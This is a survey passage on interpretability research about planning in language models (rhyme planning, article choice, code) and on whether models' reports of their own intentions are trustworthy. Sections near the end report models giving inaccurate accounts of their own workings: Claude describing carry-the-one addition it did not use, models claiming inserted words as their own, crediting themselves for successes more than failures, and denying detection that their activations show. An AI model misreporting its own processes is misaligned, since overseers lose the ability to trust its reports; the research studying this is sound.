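Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to improvise, selecting a word that made sense and rhymed with "grab it" only when it reached the end of the line. To check, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates much of the model's computation with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They then worked back from the word "rabbit" to find the features that contributed to it.

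The most important features were active on the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two rhyming words, "rabbit" and "habit". The features for these words later strengthened other features that make Claude write "rabbit".

The transcoder only approximates Claude, so the researchers tested the explanation by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to write a line such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed the middle of the line as well as the end, replacing "like a", which leads naturally to an animal, with "a powerful", which suits a habit. The researchers also traced the causes of the word "like" and found that the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons. The representation of "rabbit" therefore caused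 the model to write that word (forward planning) and shaped the earlier words to lead up to it (backward planning).

In a random sample of 25 poems, researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" that they had found elsewhere. Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. For example, it originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

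The researchers then injected "green" at each token of the carrot poem in turn, and it affected the final word only when injected at the line break. This is the most striking evidence that Claude settles the ending there, but it is limited. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that the researchers tested only one poem and didn't document how strongly they steered.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, either the transcoder missed the features or Claude improvised the lines. The 70 percent figure can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measures what Claude does with an inserted plan, not how often Claude forms one itself.

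### What counts as a plan

Researchers had looked for future words inside models before. In 2023 Koyena Pal and colleagues trained probes to predict tokens several positions ahead from a single activation. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues asked whether models plan ahead for future tokens. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pal's probes succeeded only at some layers, and that Wu's team found little information about later tokens in small models and a modest amount in larger ones.

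A successful probe is weak evidence of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) imagine a model that only writes the even numbers in order, starting from 0. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, even though the task needs no plan. For a model to count as planning, they therefore require it to have a representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions, forward planning and backward planning, both of which Claude's couplet illustrated.

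The second condition excludes cases where a model only computes information early for later use, which is called pre-caching. For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" and later write "Austin" because of it, but it can predict the next word, "is", without using that representation.

Nainani and colleagues turned the same idea into a procedure that a computer can partly automate. Suppose a model is about to write one token and will write a target token later. A feature must first pass a test they call future-token encoding: its direction in the activations has to favour the target, putting it among the tokens the feature promotes most. It must also have precursor influence, which means that subtracting the feature at an earlier position has three effects:

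1. The next token changes.
2. At least one token between the next one and the target changes.
3. The target disappears from the text.

This is stricter than Hanna and Ameisen's definition in that the plan has to affect the very next token. It is also looser, because Nainani and colleagues require only that the words leading up to the target change, whereas Hanna and Ameisen require them to prepare for it. Removing something important can change the text so much that the target no longer appears, even if the original words did nothing to prepare for it. Nainani and colleagues guard against the worst cases by labelling a result "can't say" when the altered text is nonsense or the target already appears in the prompt.

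### Improvising a poem and planning a program

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters (weights). Gemma answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They ran their procedure at every step and found no feature that passed both tests. One group of features responded to sounds such as "et", and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features that favour "habit" affected the output only at the last step. Gemma apparently combined the sound and the theme when it produced the last word, as Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to do.

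The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In one task, it had to write a program to find the largest number that can be made from a list of digits. A good solution begins `digits.sort()`, which names the list before the instruction to sort it. Just before the model wrote "digits", a feature that promotes "sort" was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model began with `max_num =` instead and never sorted the list, and its program failed the tests. The model therefore seems to have written "digits" because it was planning to write "sort" next.

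Another of their examples is weaker. Gemma wrote a formula containing the factor $(n+2)$, and the procedure traced a plan for the "2" back to the first layer of the network at the word "find" in the instructions. The model has done so little computation by that point that it is hard to see how the feature could represent a decision about the formula. The researchers acknowledge that some features pass both tests even though only one of the ten tokens they most promote appears later in the text and the others look unrelated to the task. Such features may serve several functions, and suppressing them may disrupt the program for reasons unrelated to the target.

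The team examined 60 programming tasks that the instruction-trained version of Gemma had solved. The procedure clearly classified 24 of them, 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often planned too, but for the wrong thing. In the formula task, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. Post-training may therefore help a model settle on a good plan more than it creates the ability to plan, although 13 tasks are too few to be confident.

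### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen studied planning over a much shorter distance. They asked models in the Qwen-3 family to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if the model is going to write "accountant", and "a" if it is going to write "bookkeeper". Suppose a model would write "accountant" with probability 0.7, "auditor" with 0.1 and "bookkeeper" with 0.2. To match its own later choice of noun, it should give "an" the probability

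$$P(\text{an}) = 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8$$

A model that ignored the noun would write "a", which is far more common in English. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion did better, and the model with 14 billion wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it. The smaller models didn't fail for lack of the answer, since in a similar task about how many dogs were left, some calculated the number correctly and still wrote "there are 1 dog".

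Inside the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and activated other features that favour "an". When the researchers set the features for the planned words to zero, the model made more mistakes on sentences that needed "an". When they multiplied these features by five in sentences where a model had failed, it wrote "an" much more often, while boosting random features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect on sentences that needed "a", perhaps because a model writes "a" by default and needs a plan only to write "an".

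Two other explanations would not involve planning. The feature for "accountant" might point in nearly the same direction as the one that produces "an", so that boosting one directly boosts the other. To test this, the researchers froze all the other features and boosted the planning features again. The effect became much weaker and harmed the output as often as it helped, so most of the influence must pass through other features. The model might also have learned "an accountant" as if it were one long word. That is harder to rule out, but it doesn't explain "there is 1 dog left" well, which the largest model also got right for similar reasons.

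### Rhymes in open models

Hanna and Ameisen next gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60 percent of the time. Its features suggested that it usually started the second line with little information about how the line would end. Late in the line, features that mark an approaching line ending became active and caused the model to attend back to the last word of the first line. This made the rhyme sound available in time for the final word.

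The researchers tested this by suppressing the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosting those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, and the words before it also changed. To test whether those words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word and asked the model, still steered towards the new rhyme, to fill the gap. It was as likely to produce the new rhyme after the altered words as after the original ones. They conclude that the models plan forward in couplets but show little backward planning.

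Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion about 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used steering vectors, which don't require a transcoder. To steer a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they averaged its activations over 85 lines of each kind and added the difference to a single token:

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{pain}} - \bar h_{\text{sick}})$$

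Here $\bar h$ is the average activation at the chosen position, and the factor 1.5 makes the effect more consistent. One of the first lines given to the model describes a house of "sturdy, reddish brick". Gemma2 9B, a model with nine billion parameters, continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "pain", it tended to end the line with "sun and rain".

Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word to test whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it. In all 23 models, the remaining words led to the intended rhyme more often than chance. The researchers also steered models at the end of a question towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye", and every model shifted from "an" towards "a" before it wrote the noun. They call implicit planning a universal mechanism, although they found it weaker in small models.

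The two studies of couplets may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hanna and Ameisen left the steered first line in place when they asked for the missing word. The model could get the rhyme from that line, so any help from the words in between would be hard to detect. Maar and colleagues removed that source, which makes their test more sensitive. But a line can pass their test even if only its last few words prepare for the rhyme, as "sun and" prepares for "rain". In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that did most to carry the rhyme forward usually mattered only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features in the larger Qwen-3 models that set up short phrases such as "in the night". Both studies are consistent with models preparing an ending a few words in advance, whereas Claude's word "like" came early in its line, as the fourth word.

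### Is the plan at the line break?

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families represent the coming rhyme at the line break, as Claude seems to. Probes could read the rhyme from the activations there, and did so more clearly in the largest model of each family. In ordinary prose, probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. The models therefore seem to gather information about the ending when the task requires it.

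Ma and Rui used patching to test whether the models relied on this information. Patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. They used pairs of first lines that ended differently, such as "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". If the rhyme depends on the activations at the line break, copying them from the "fear" run into the "fright" run should produce a line that rhymes with "fear".

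| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word of line one | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

These figures are for patches to every layer at once. Patching one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3-27B differs. In its early layers, only the last word of the first line mattered. Around layer 30 of 62, that word's effect fell sharply, while the effect of the line break rose to a peak of 0.63 at layer 33 (95 percent confidence interval 0.48 to 0.78). The rhyme information had moved from the word to the line break, so changing the word after that came too late. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads. Patching only the rhyme information that these heads carried produced the new rhyme 57 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the peak effect ($0.57/0.63$).

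The interval is wide because the study used only five pairs of lines. But a separate experiment with steering vectors and far more data gave the same result for the largest model of each family. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui counted rhymes and didn't test whether the earlier words led up to them, so their result is evidence only of forward planning.

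Probes showed that the other models already had information about the rhyme at the line break, but the models didn't rely on the information there. Instead, they used attention to retrieve the last word of the first line, which a model can do at any time.

Éric Jacopin's experiments on smaller models show how easily something else can be mistaken for a plan. In the first version of *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), he reported replicating Claude's planning site in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, a claim he has since corrected. Steering worked at only one position, but that was the last token before the rhyme, where an injected word can directly become the next word.

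Jacopin then ended the prompt at the line break, so that Gemma 2 2B had to write the whole line, and injected "around" at that point. "Around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 attempts. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with the original poem's "about". Counting only whether the injected word appeared would therefore have made the experiment look very successful. He also patched in the line break from poems with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, which could easily be chance. He doesn't think this refutes the finding about Claude, since his largest model has only 2.6 billion parameters.

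### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | What the researchers counted | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Injected word ends the line; earlier words adapt | Forward and backward planning from the line break |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Next word, later words and target all change | Improvisation in the carrot couplet |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | New rhyme; earlier words make it more likely | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
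| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | New rhyme; earlier words suggest it without the first line | Some planning in all models |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | New rhyme | Line break matters only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | New rhyme | No effect from the line break |

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as "planning". On a loose definition, a model plans if a change at the end of the first line alters the next rhyme. Nearly every model that can rhyme would meet this definition, since the rhyme depends on how the first line ends. A stricter definition requires the opening words of the second line to already lead up to a particular ending. The evidence for this kind of planning is strongest for Claude, and there is little for the open models.

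The result also depends on which position is patched. A model could work out a suitable ending again for each word without ever storing one at the line break. Patching the line break would then have no effect, even though the rhyme might influence every word. So a negative result at that position rules out a plan stored there, but it doesn't show that the model improvises.

Size helps with short-range planning, as the Qwen-3 models' use of "an" shows, but it doesn't fully explain the results on couplets. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B and makes no use of the line break, while Maar and colleagues found that Gemma2 9B does. Something about how Google designed or trained these models probably matters, but nobody has identified it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to predict text, and that reinforcement learning may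 encourage planning more strongly because models have to continue from text they generated themselves.

Finally, the tools differ. A transcoder can reveal only the features it has learned, and the choice of feature can change a result enormously. In one of Jacopin's experiments on Qwen3-0.6B, replacing one injected feature with another raised its effect from 3.5 times the normal probability of the target word to 33,860 times. Even the larger figure means little in practice, because the normal probability was so small:

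$$2.7 \times 10^{-7} \times 33{,}860 \approx 0.009$$

The model would still write the target word in less than 1% of attempts. Patching avoids the problem of choosing features, since it copies a state the model produced. But it copies everything in that state, so it can't show by itself whether the state contained a planned word, a rhyme sound or just information about how the last line ended.

### Newer Claude models

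Most of the open models in these experiments are much weaker than the leading systems of 2026. Outsiders can't inspect the weights of those leading systems, so the evidence on them comes mainly from the companies that make them. Anthropic researchers returned to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, using a tool that turns activations into English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

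The tool consists of two modified copies of the model. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, which rewards descriptions that preserve more of the information. At the line break after "grab it", before Opus 4.6 had written the second line, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

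The descriptions can be wrong. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quotation from the text, which didn't contain it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says its researchers look for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims, and check them by other methods. A version of Claude writes the descriptions, and in this case it might infer "rabbit" from an activation that contained only the carrot and the form of a rhyme.

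The researchers therefore edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version and steered Opus 4.6 at the line break with the difference between the two. The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

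The experiment shows that the activation at the line break affects the ending. It is less clear that the researchers replaced a plan, because they also replaced the carrot with cheese. A model that improvised its rhymes might end the line with "mouse" because something earlier now suggested cheese. An edit that changed only the planned word would separate the two explanations. Lindsey and colleagues came closer to this when they injected "green", since nothing in the moonlit poem suggested that word.

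Another Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), describes a method for finding words that a model is ready to use. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers average over a thousand texts to find the direction in the activations that would make the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They can then list the words that a given activation makes more likely. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", neither of which appeared in the prompt or the answer.

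Those two words seem to keep track of a task, which is part of carrying out a plan. But a word on such a list isn't necessarily planned. The model was disposed to say "halfway" if an occasion arose, but none did. Someone using this method to look for a planned rhyme would still have to change the representation and see whether the line changed too.

### Which requirements of choice a planned rhyme meets

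The couplet experiments fit List's two conditions for control unusually well. The first condition is that the agent would have acted differently without the state. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote about a habit instead. The second is that the same state leads to the same action in similar circumstances. When researchers injected a word into other poems, Claude ended the line with that word in 70 percent of cases. Claude also changed the middle of the line, which helps with Davidson's problem of deviant causes. In Jacopin's experiment, a representation of "around" caused the model to write "around", but in the wrong place and with no preparation. Claude's representation of "rabbit" led it to first write words that made a rabbit a sensible ending.

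A system can meet Frankfurt's requirement of guidance without a plan. When Jacopin's intervention made Gemma 2 2B begin its line with "around", the model often still ended on the poem's original rhyme. This is a small case of a system correcting its course after a disturbance, yet Gemma showed no sign of having set the ending in advance. It could get the rhyme from the first line when it reached the end of its own.

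A choice in the fuller sense also needs a reason that favours one option. Altering the rhyme features changed the final word, so Claude's selection depended on the rhyme, which is also the reason a poet would give. But "habit" also rhymes, and Claude had features for both words. The carrot would be a good reason to prefer "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues altered the rhyme and the planned words but not the carrot, so their interventions don't establish that the carrot led Claude to prefer "rabbit".

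The evidence for a stable intention of Bratman's kind is weaker still. Claude's plan lasts for one line. When the researchers injected "green" after a line ending in "light", Claude usually carried out the new plan even though it spoiled the rhyme. A person who intends to use a word because it rhymes should drop it on noticing that it doesn't. This comparison is a little unfair, because the injection may have been too strong for the rest of the network to override. The experiments also don't address ownership, since a model asked for a couplet could plan an excellent one without having any aim beyond continuing the text.

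Anscombe's distinction between intending and predicting raises a harder problem. The features for "rabbit" represent the word in many contexts, so their content doesn't show whether they are part of a plan. At the line break, Claude might represent "rabbit" as the word it is going to bring about, or as the word that would probably end a poem like this. Since a language model writes what it predicts, either state would make "like a starving" more likely. Anscombe distinguished the shopper's list from the detective's by what each man would correct if the list and the purchases didn't match. A similar test for Claude would be to make it begin the second line with "His hunger was a powerful". If "habit" immediately replaced "rabbit" in Claude's representations, the "rabbit" representation would look like a prediction that was revised on new evidence. If Claude instead tried to steer the line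 back to a rabbit, it would look more like an intention.

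## Experiments on options not taken and on models' reports of intent

Claude had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" before it began its line about the hungry man. On several accounts of choice, the chooser must represent more than one option, as Claude did here, and on some the result must also be the chooser's own. Researchers have searched models' activations for traces of rejected options, and have studied ownership by asking models whether they meant what they wrote.

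### Decoding the path not taken

Someone who sees a driver turn left at a junction can't tell whether she considered turning right. She may have compared the two roads or simply gone the way she always goes. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, separates three things that researchers might find inside a model before it answers:

- Content: the activations contain information about where an option would lead.
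- Computation: the model works out where the option would lead.
- Causal guidance: the information affects which option the model selects.

Researchers need separate evidence that a model contains information about an option, that it works out where the option leads, and that the result affects its answer. For example, a model may contain information about a road just because the prompt includes a map. It may also work out where that road leads without the result affecting its answer.

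Sion looked for information about the rejected option in the activations of Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google. The model read the rules of a small maze in which actions A and B began separate routes through arbitrarily named states, and it had to answer with the letter of the better action. In a preliminary test, it solved all 60 two-step mazes and 48 of 60 four-step ones. Sion then trained a probe on the activations just before the answer to identify, from six candidates, the second state on the route that the model rejected.

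Sion first planned to use the last state on the rejected route. But in 300 trial mazes, that state always had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a program could have identified it by reading one number.

The mazes came in pairs with the same best action but different rejected routes, and the probe had to be right in both mazes. Random guessing would succeed on $(1/6)^2 \approx 0.028$ of pairs. Sion fixed the method and the criterion for success before opening the test data. The probe succeeded on 0.020 of the 293 pairs, or about six. A simple program that used seven features of the text and the model's answer, but no activations, succeeded on 0.195, or about 57.

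Later checks showed that the probe couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt linked directly to the chosen action. The probe represented each candidate state by the input vectors for its name, which don't depend on the maze. Sion then tried a new probe that used the activations Gemma computed for each name as it appeared in the maze. In 69 percent of the development pairs, this probe correctly identified the rejected state in both mazes.

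This success had a simpler explanation. Only two states lay two steps from the start, one on each route. A decoder that recognises the state on the chosen route can identify the other by elimination, without any information about the rejected route. Sion built a decoder that did this, and it scored 0.818, better than the probe's 0.688.

### A maze that defeats elimination

Sion redesigned the mazes so that the rejected route forks. One branch leads to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the paired maze switches which branch has the reward. The names, the chosen route and the best action stay the same. Recognising the chosen route no longer helps, because both candidates lie on the rejected one.

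In the main version, both candidates' names came before the rules that differed, so Gemma's activations for the names were identical in the two mazes of each pair. A decoder that used only these activations and the model's choice would have to give the same answer for both mazes, so it could be right in at most one of them.

Sion also had to correct the chance level. A decoder that guesses independently in each maze gets both mazes in a pair right a quarter of the time, but one that always gives opposite answers for the two mazes gets both right half the time, even with no information about the rejected route. Sion therefore scored each maze separately, which makes the chance level one half for both kinds of guessing.

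The first run was inconclusive because the probe failed a check on an easier task, but it passed after training on more mazes. It then picked out a state on the chosen route from twelve candidates with 0.886 accuracy and identified how that route continued with 0.756 accuracy. For the rejected route it scored only 0.521 ($p = 0.18$), and random guessing would do at least this well about 18 percent of the time.

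This result doesn't show that Gemma had no representation of the rejected route. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.480 to 0.557, so a small effect is still possible. Sion estimated that a further test with 600 groups of mazes would have had only about a 35 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.02. The probe also read the model's state at only one position and could detect only certain patterns, so Gemma might have represented the route earlier or in another form.

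One exploratory result points the other way. When Gemma read the differing rules before the candidates' names, the probe identified the rejected continuation with an accuracy of 0.703. Some information about that continuation was therefore available, although the experiment can't show how the model arrived at it. Sion didn't alter any activations, and so didn't test whether such information guides the model's choice.

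### Unused routes and future chess moves

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found clearer signs of unused options in small models that they trained to find routes on maps. Each map had two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate places in common. When a model had taken one correct route, the researchers asked whether its activations before the answer contained information about the other. They compressed the activations and the routes into short codes and measured the mutual information between them:

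$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information is zero when knowing one code does not help predict the other. The researchers divided the mutual information for the unused correct route by that for the decoy, so a ratio above 1 means the activations contained more information about the correct route.

| Training | Short routes | Long routes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | 7.60 | 1.45 |
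| Predicting several tokens at once | 6.29 | 1.82 |

Elimination can't easily explain these ratios, because knowing which route the model took doesn't reveal which of the other two is correct. But the researchers didn't test whether the information affected the answer. The two correct routes were also equally good, so taking one of them was at most picking, whereas Sion's rejected routes were worse than the chosen ones. Models may keep track of other right answers more than of options they have ruled out, but the two studies differ in too many ways to establish this.

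Chess provides better evidence of causal guidance. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that processes each square much as a language model processes a token. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. The activations on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's output, and some attention heads carried information from those squares back to the squares of earlier moves.

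Those future moves belonged to the best line, so they weren't rejected options. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, adds evidence that Leela considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues, however, that preferences the network learned in training can override its look-ahead. Leela shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead, but it learned from chess, where looking ahead directly helps to win. Language models may learn something different from text.

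### Words the model didn't write

Keshet holds that language models can't regard their outputs as their own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested the narrower question of whether a model can distinguish words it was going to produce from words someone else put in its reply.

In the experiment, a user asks Claude which word comes to mind when it reads a sentence, such as one about an old clock ticking on a wall. Before Claude can answer, the experimenter writes a random word, such as "bread", into its reply. The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude typically answers that it was an accident.

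Lindsey then added a pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations while Claude was reading the sentence, before "bread" appeared in the reply. To find this pattern, he recorded the activations just before Claude would answer a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. With the pattern added, Claude disowned the word less often and sometimes said that it had meant to say it.

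Lindsey ran the test on 50 random pairs of sentences and words, using nine Claude models from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. Disavowals fell most in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and many of the other models showed a smaller drop. In Opus 4.1, the drop occurred only when he planted the pattern in a certain range of layers, and it peaked just past the middle of the network.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations. Lindsey planted an unrelated word to check whether any disturbance would make Claude accept "bread", and found that the effect depended on the planted word matching the inserted one. Planting "bread" after the word had appeared, while Claude read the user's question about it, didn't have a similar effect. Lindsey also measured whether Claude could still copy the sentence, in case the planted pattern had overwritten what it read.

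The results suggest that Claude partly checks the word against a state it computed earlier, instead of just rereading the conversation and judging whether "bread" fits. Lindsey suggests a simple mechanism in which attention compares the word in the reply with what the earlier activations predicted. He calls those predictions intentions because the assistant's predictions ordinarily become its words. But Anscombe distinguished intending from predicting, and a model that only compared each word with its own prediction would pass the test, so passing it doesn't show that the earlier state was an intention.

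The planted cases are also odd as examples of error. In another experiment with the same question, Lindsey let Claude answer freely, and it often gave a word related to the planted one. So with "bread" planted, Claude might well have said "bread" if nobody had written it first. Its claim to have meant the word would then be partly right about what it was disposed to say, but wrong about why the word appeared. Davidson's cook is in a similar position when he wants to add sage and somebody bumps his hand. (The two experiments worked best at different layers, so the comparison is a loose one.)

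When Opus 4.1 accepted an inserted word, it also invented an explanation of how the word had come to mind. In one of Lindsey's examples, the explanation was so strange that the model withdrew it. The planted pattern may have changed the model's dispositions, but no train of thought had led from the sentence to the word.

### Follow-up studies

The closest follow-up, *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026), used the open model Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers gave it open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. Across 50 runs of each request, the post-trained model kept returning to the same few topics, while the base model's topics varied much more. The researchers then began the model's answer with other words, such as "Haggis is", let it continue, and afterwards asked it whether someone else had written the beginning.

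In five subject areas, the model gave a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99 to the answer that somebody else had written its response. The researchers then replaced its stored results for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis, and the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. They also produced the opposite error. In all eight areas they tried, a swap at some point made the model disown an answer it had written itself.

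The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the model seems to use the stored results only when it reports. But these results record the request as well as any intention. After the swap, the model may have treated the request as one about haggis and judged that the answer fitted it, as anyone reading the altered conversation could. Lindsey's experiment is less open to this objection because he planted a single word and left the request unchanged.

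Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that post-trained models respond differently to their own text without being asked about it. Five models each answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all five sets of answers. Every model was most certain about the next token, as measured by entropy, when reading its own answers. The base version of Llama showed no such difference. This is a modest kind of ownership, and the model's explicit reports don't seem to rely on it, since its verdict didn't change when the researchers transferred only the part of the swapped information related to surprise and entropy.

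Other teams have repeated a related experiment, in which a model must say whether researchers have planted a concept in its activations. In Lindsey's version, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials under the best conditions, and it reported no planted concept in 100 trials where there was none. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also found moderate success and no false alarms. Their models did best when they spoke as the post-trained assistant. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reproduced the effect in two large open models, but argues that such models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

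A model's denial can be unreliable too. *Latent Introspection* describes a model whose answers denied that anyone had planted a concept, although its activations contained clear signs of detection. When the prompt explained how a model might detect such changes, the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, with almost no increase in false alarms. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with statements about authorship, which often depend on surface cues such as style and formatting. They also found that some models claim successful work as their own more readily than failures.

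### Carrying the one

A model can also give a good explanation that doesn't match what it did. Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, traced its features, and found two calculations running side by side. One estimated the sum, the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and the two together gave the model's answer of 95.

When researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it said it had used the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the one and then adding the tens. The method is correct, but the researchers found no sign that Claude had used it. Claude had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had learned separately to produce the right digits.

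Planting "bread" in Claude's earlier internal state changed its answer when it was asked whether it had meant the word, so the answer depended on that state. Claude's explanation of how it did the addition, however, seems to have come from general knowledge about arithmetic. A model's report that an output matched what it was about to produce may therefore deserve more trust than its explanation of how or why it produced that output.

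### How people explain their own choices

People also invent reasons without meaning to deceive, which psychologists call confabulation. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but people favoured the one on the far right by almost four to one. They explained their choice by its quality, and nobody mentioned its position.

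A 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues was more like Lindsey's. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used a conjuring trick to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some explained their choice by citing a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

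In a 1999 experiment, Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley planted an idea, much as Lindsey did. Two people moved a cursor together over pictures of small objects. One was secretly working for the experimenters and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. The other person felt more strongly that they had intended the stop if they had heard the object's name a few seconds before it. Hearing the name just after the stop had less effect, and Lindsey's late planting of "bread" also failed.

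These experiments undermine the argument that a model has no intentions because it sometimes confabulates them, since people have intentions and also confabulate them. But the experiments don't show that models have intentions. We count people's errors as mistakes about their own minds because we have plenty of other evidence that people have minds, whereas whether a language model has a mind is part of the dispute.

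### What "I meant to say that" is worth

The value of such a statement as evidence depends on how much more often a model makes it when it is true than when it is false. In terms of odds,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{claims it} \mid \text{meant it})}{P(\text{claims it} \mid \text{did not mean it})}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model reports intending 95 percent of the words it meant and 20 percent of those it didn't. The ratio of these rates is 4.75, so if the odds that it meant a word were even, a report of intent raises the probability to about 83 percent. If something in the conversation has primed the model, as the planted pattern did, it might also report intending 60 percent of the words it didn't mean, which would lower the ratio to about 1.6 and the probability to 61 percent. If a model gives the same textbook explanation whatever it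 did internally, the ratio is 1 and the explanation is no evidence of how it got its answer.

Post-training can change these rates without changing what a model intends. Developers could train a model to apologise for every odd word or to stand by everything it wrote. An investigator would therefore have to measure the rates for the particular model and kind of question.

The investigator can also compare the model's report of its intent with its behavior. If Claude reports that it meant "bread", she can delete the word and have the model answer again several times. If it never produces "bread" again, the report looks doubtful. Similarly, if a person says he meant to take the left-hand road, we expect him to turn back when he finds himself on the right-hand one.

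Even a reliable report may show that a model intended an act under one description but not under another. If the furniture chatbot reports that it meant to write "fireproof", this may be good evidence that it used the word intentionally, but not that it meant to mislead the customer.

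## Tests of goals and intent from behaviour

An investigator who doesn't trust a model's account of what it meant can change the model's situation and watch what it does. Suppose an office assistant built on a language model is about to remind a customer of an unpaid invoice. If it drops the reminder when told that the customer has already paid, its goal was probably to get the invoice paid. Computer scientists have turned this idea into formal definitions of intent.

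### Removing the reason for an act

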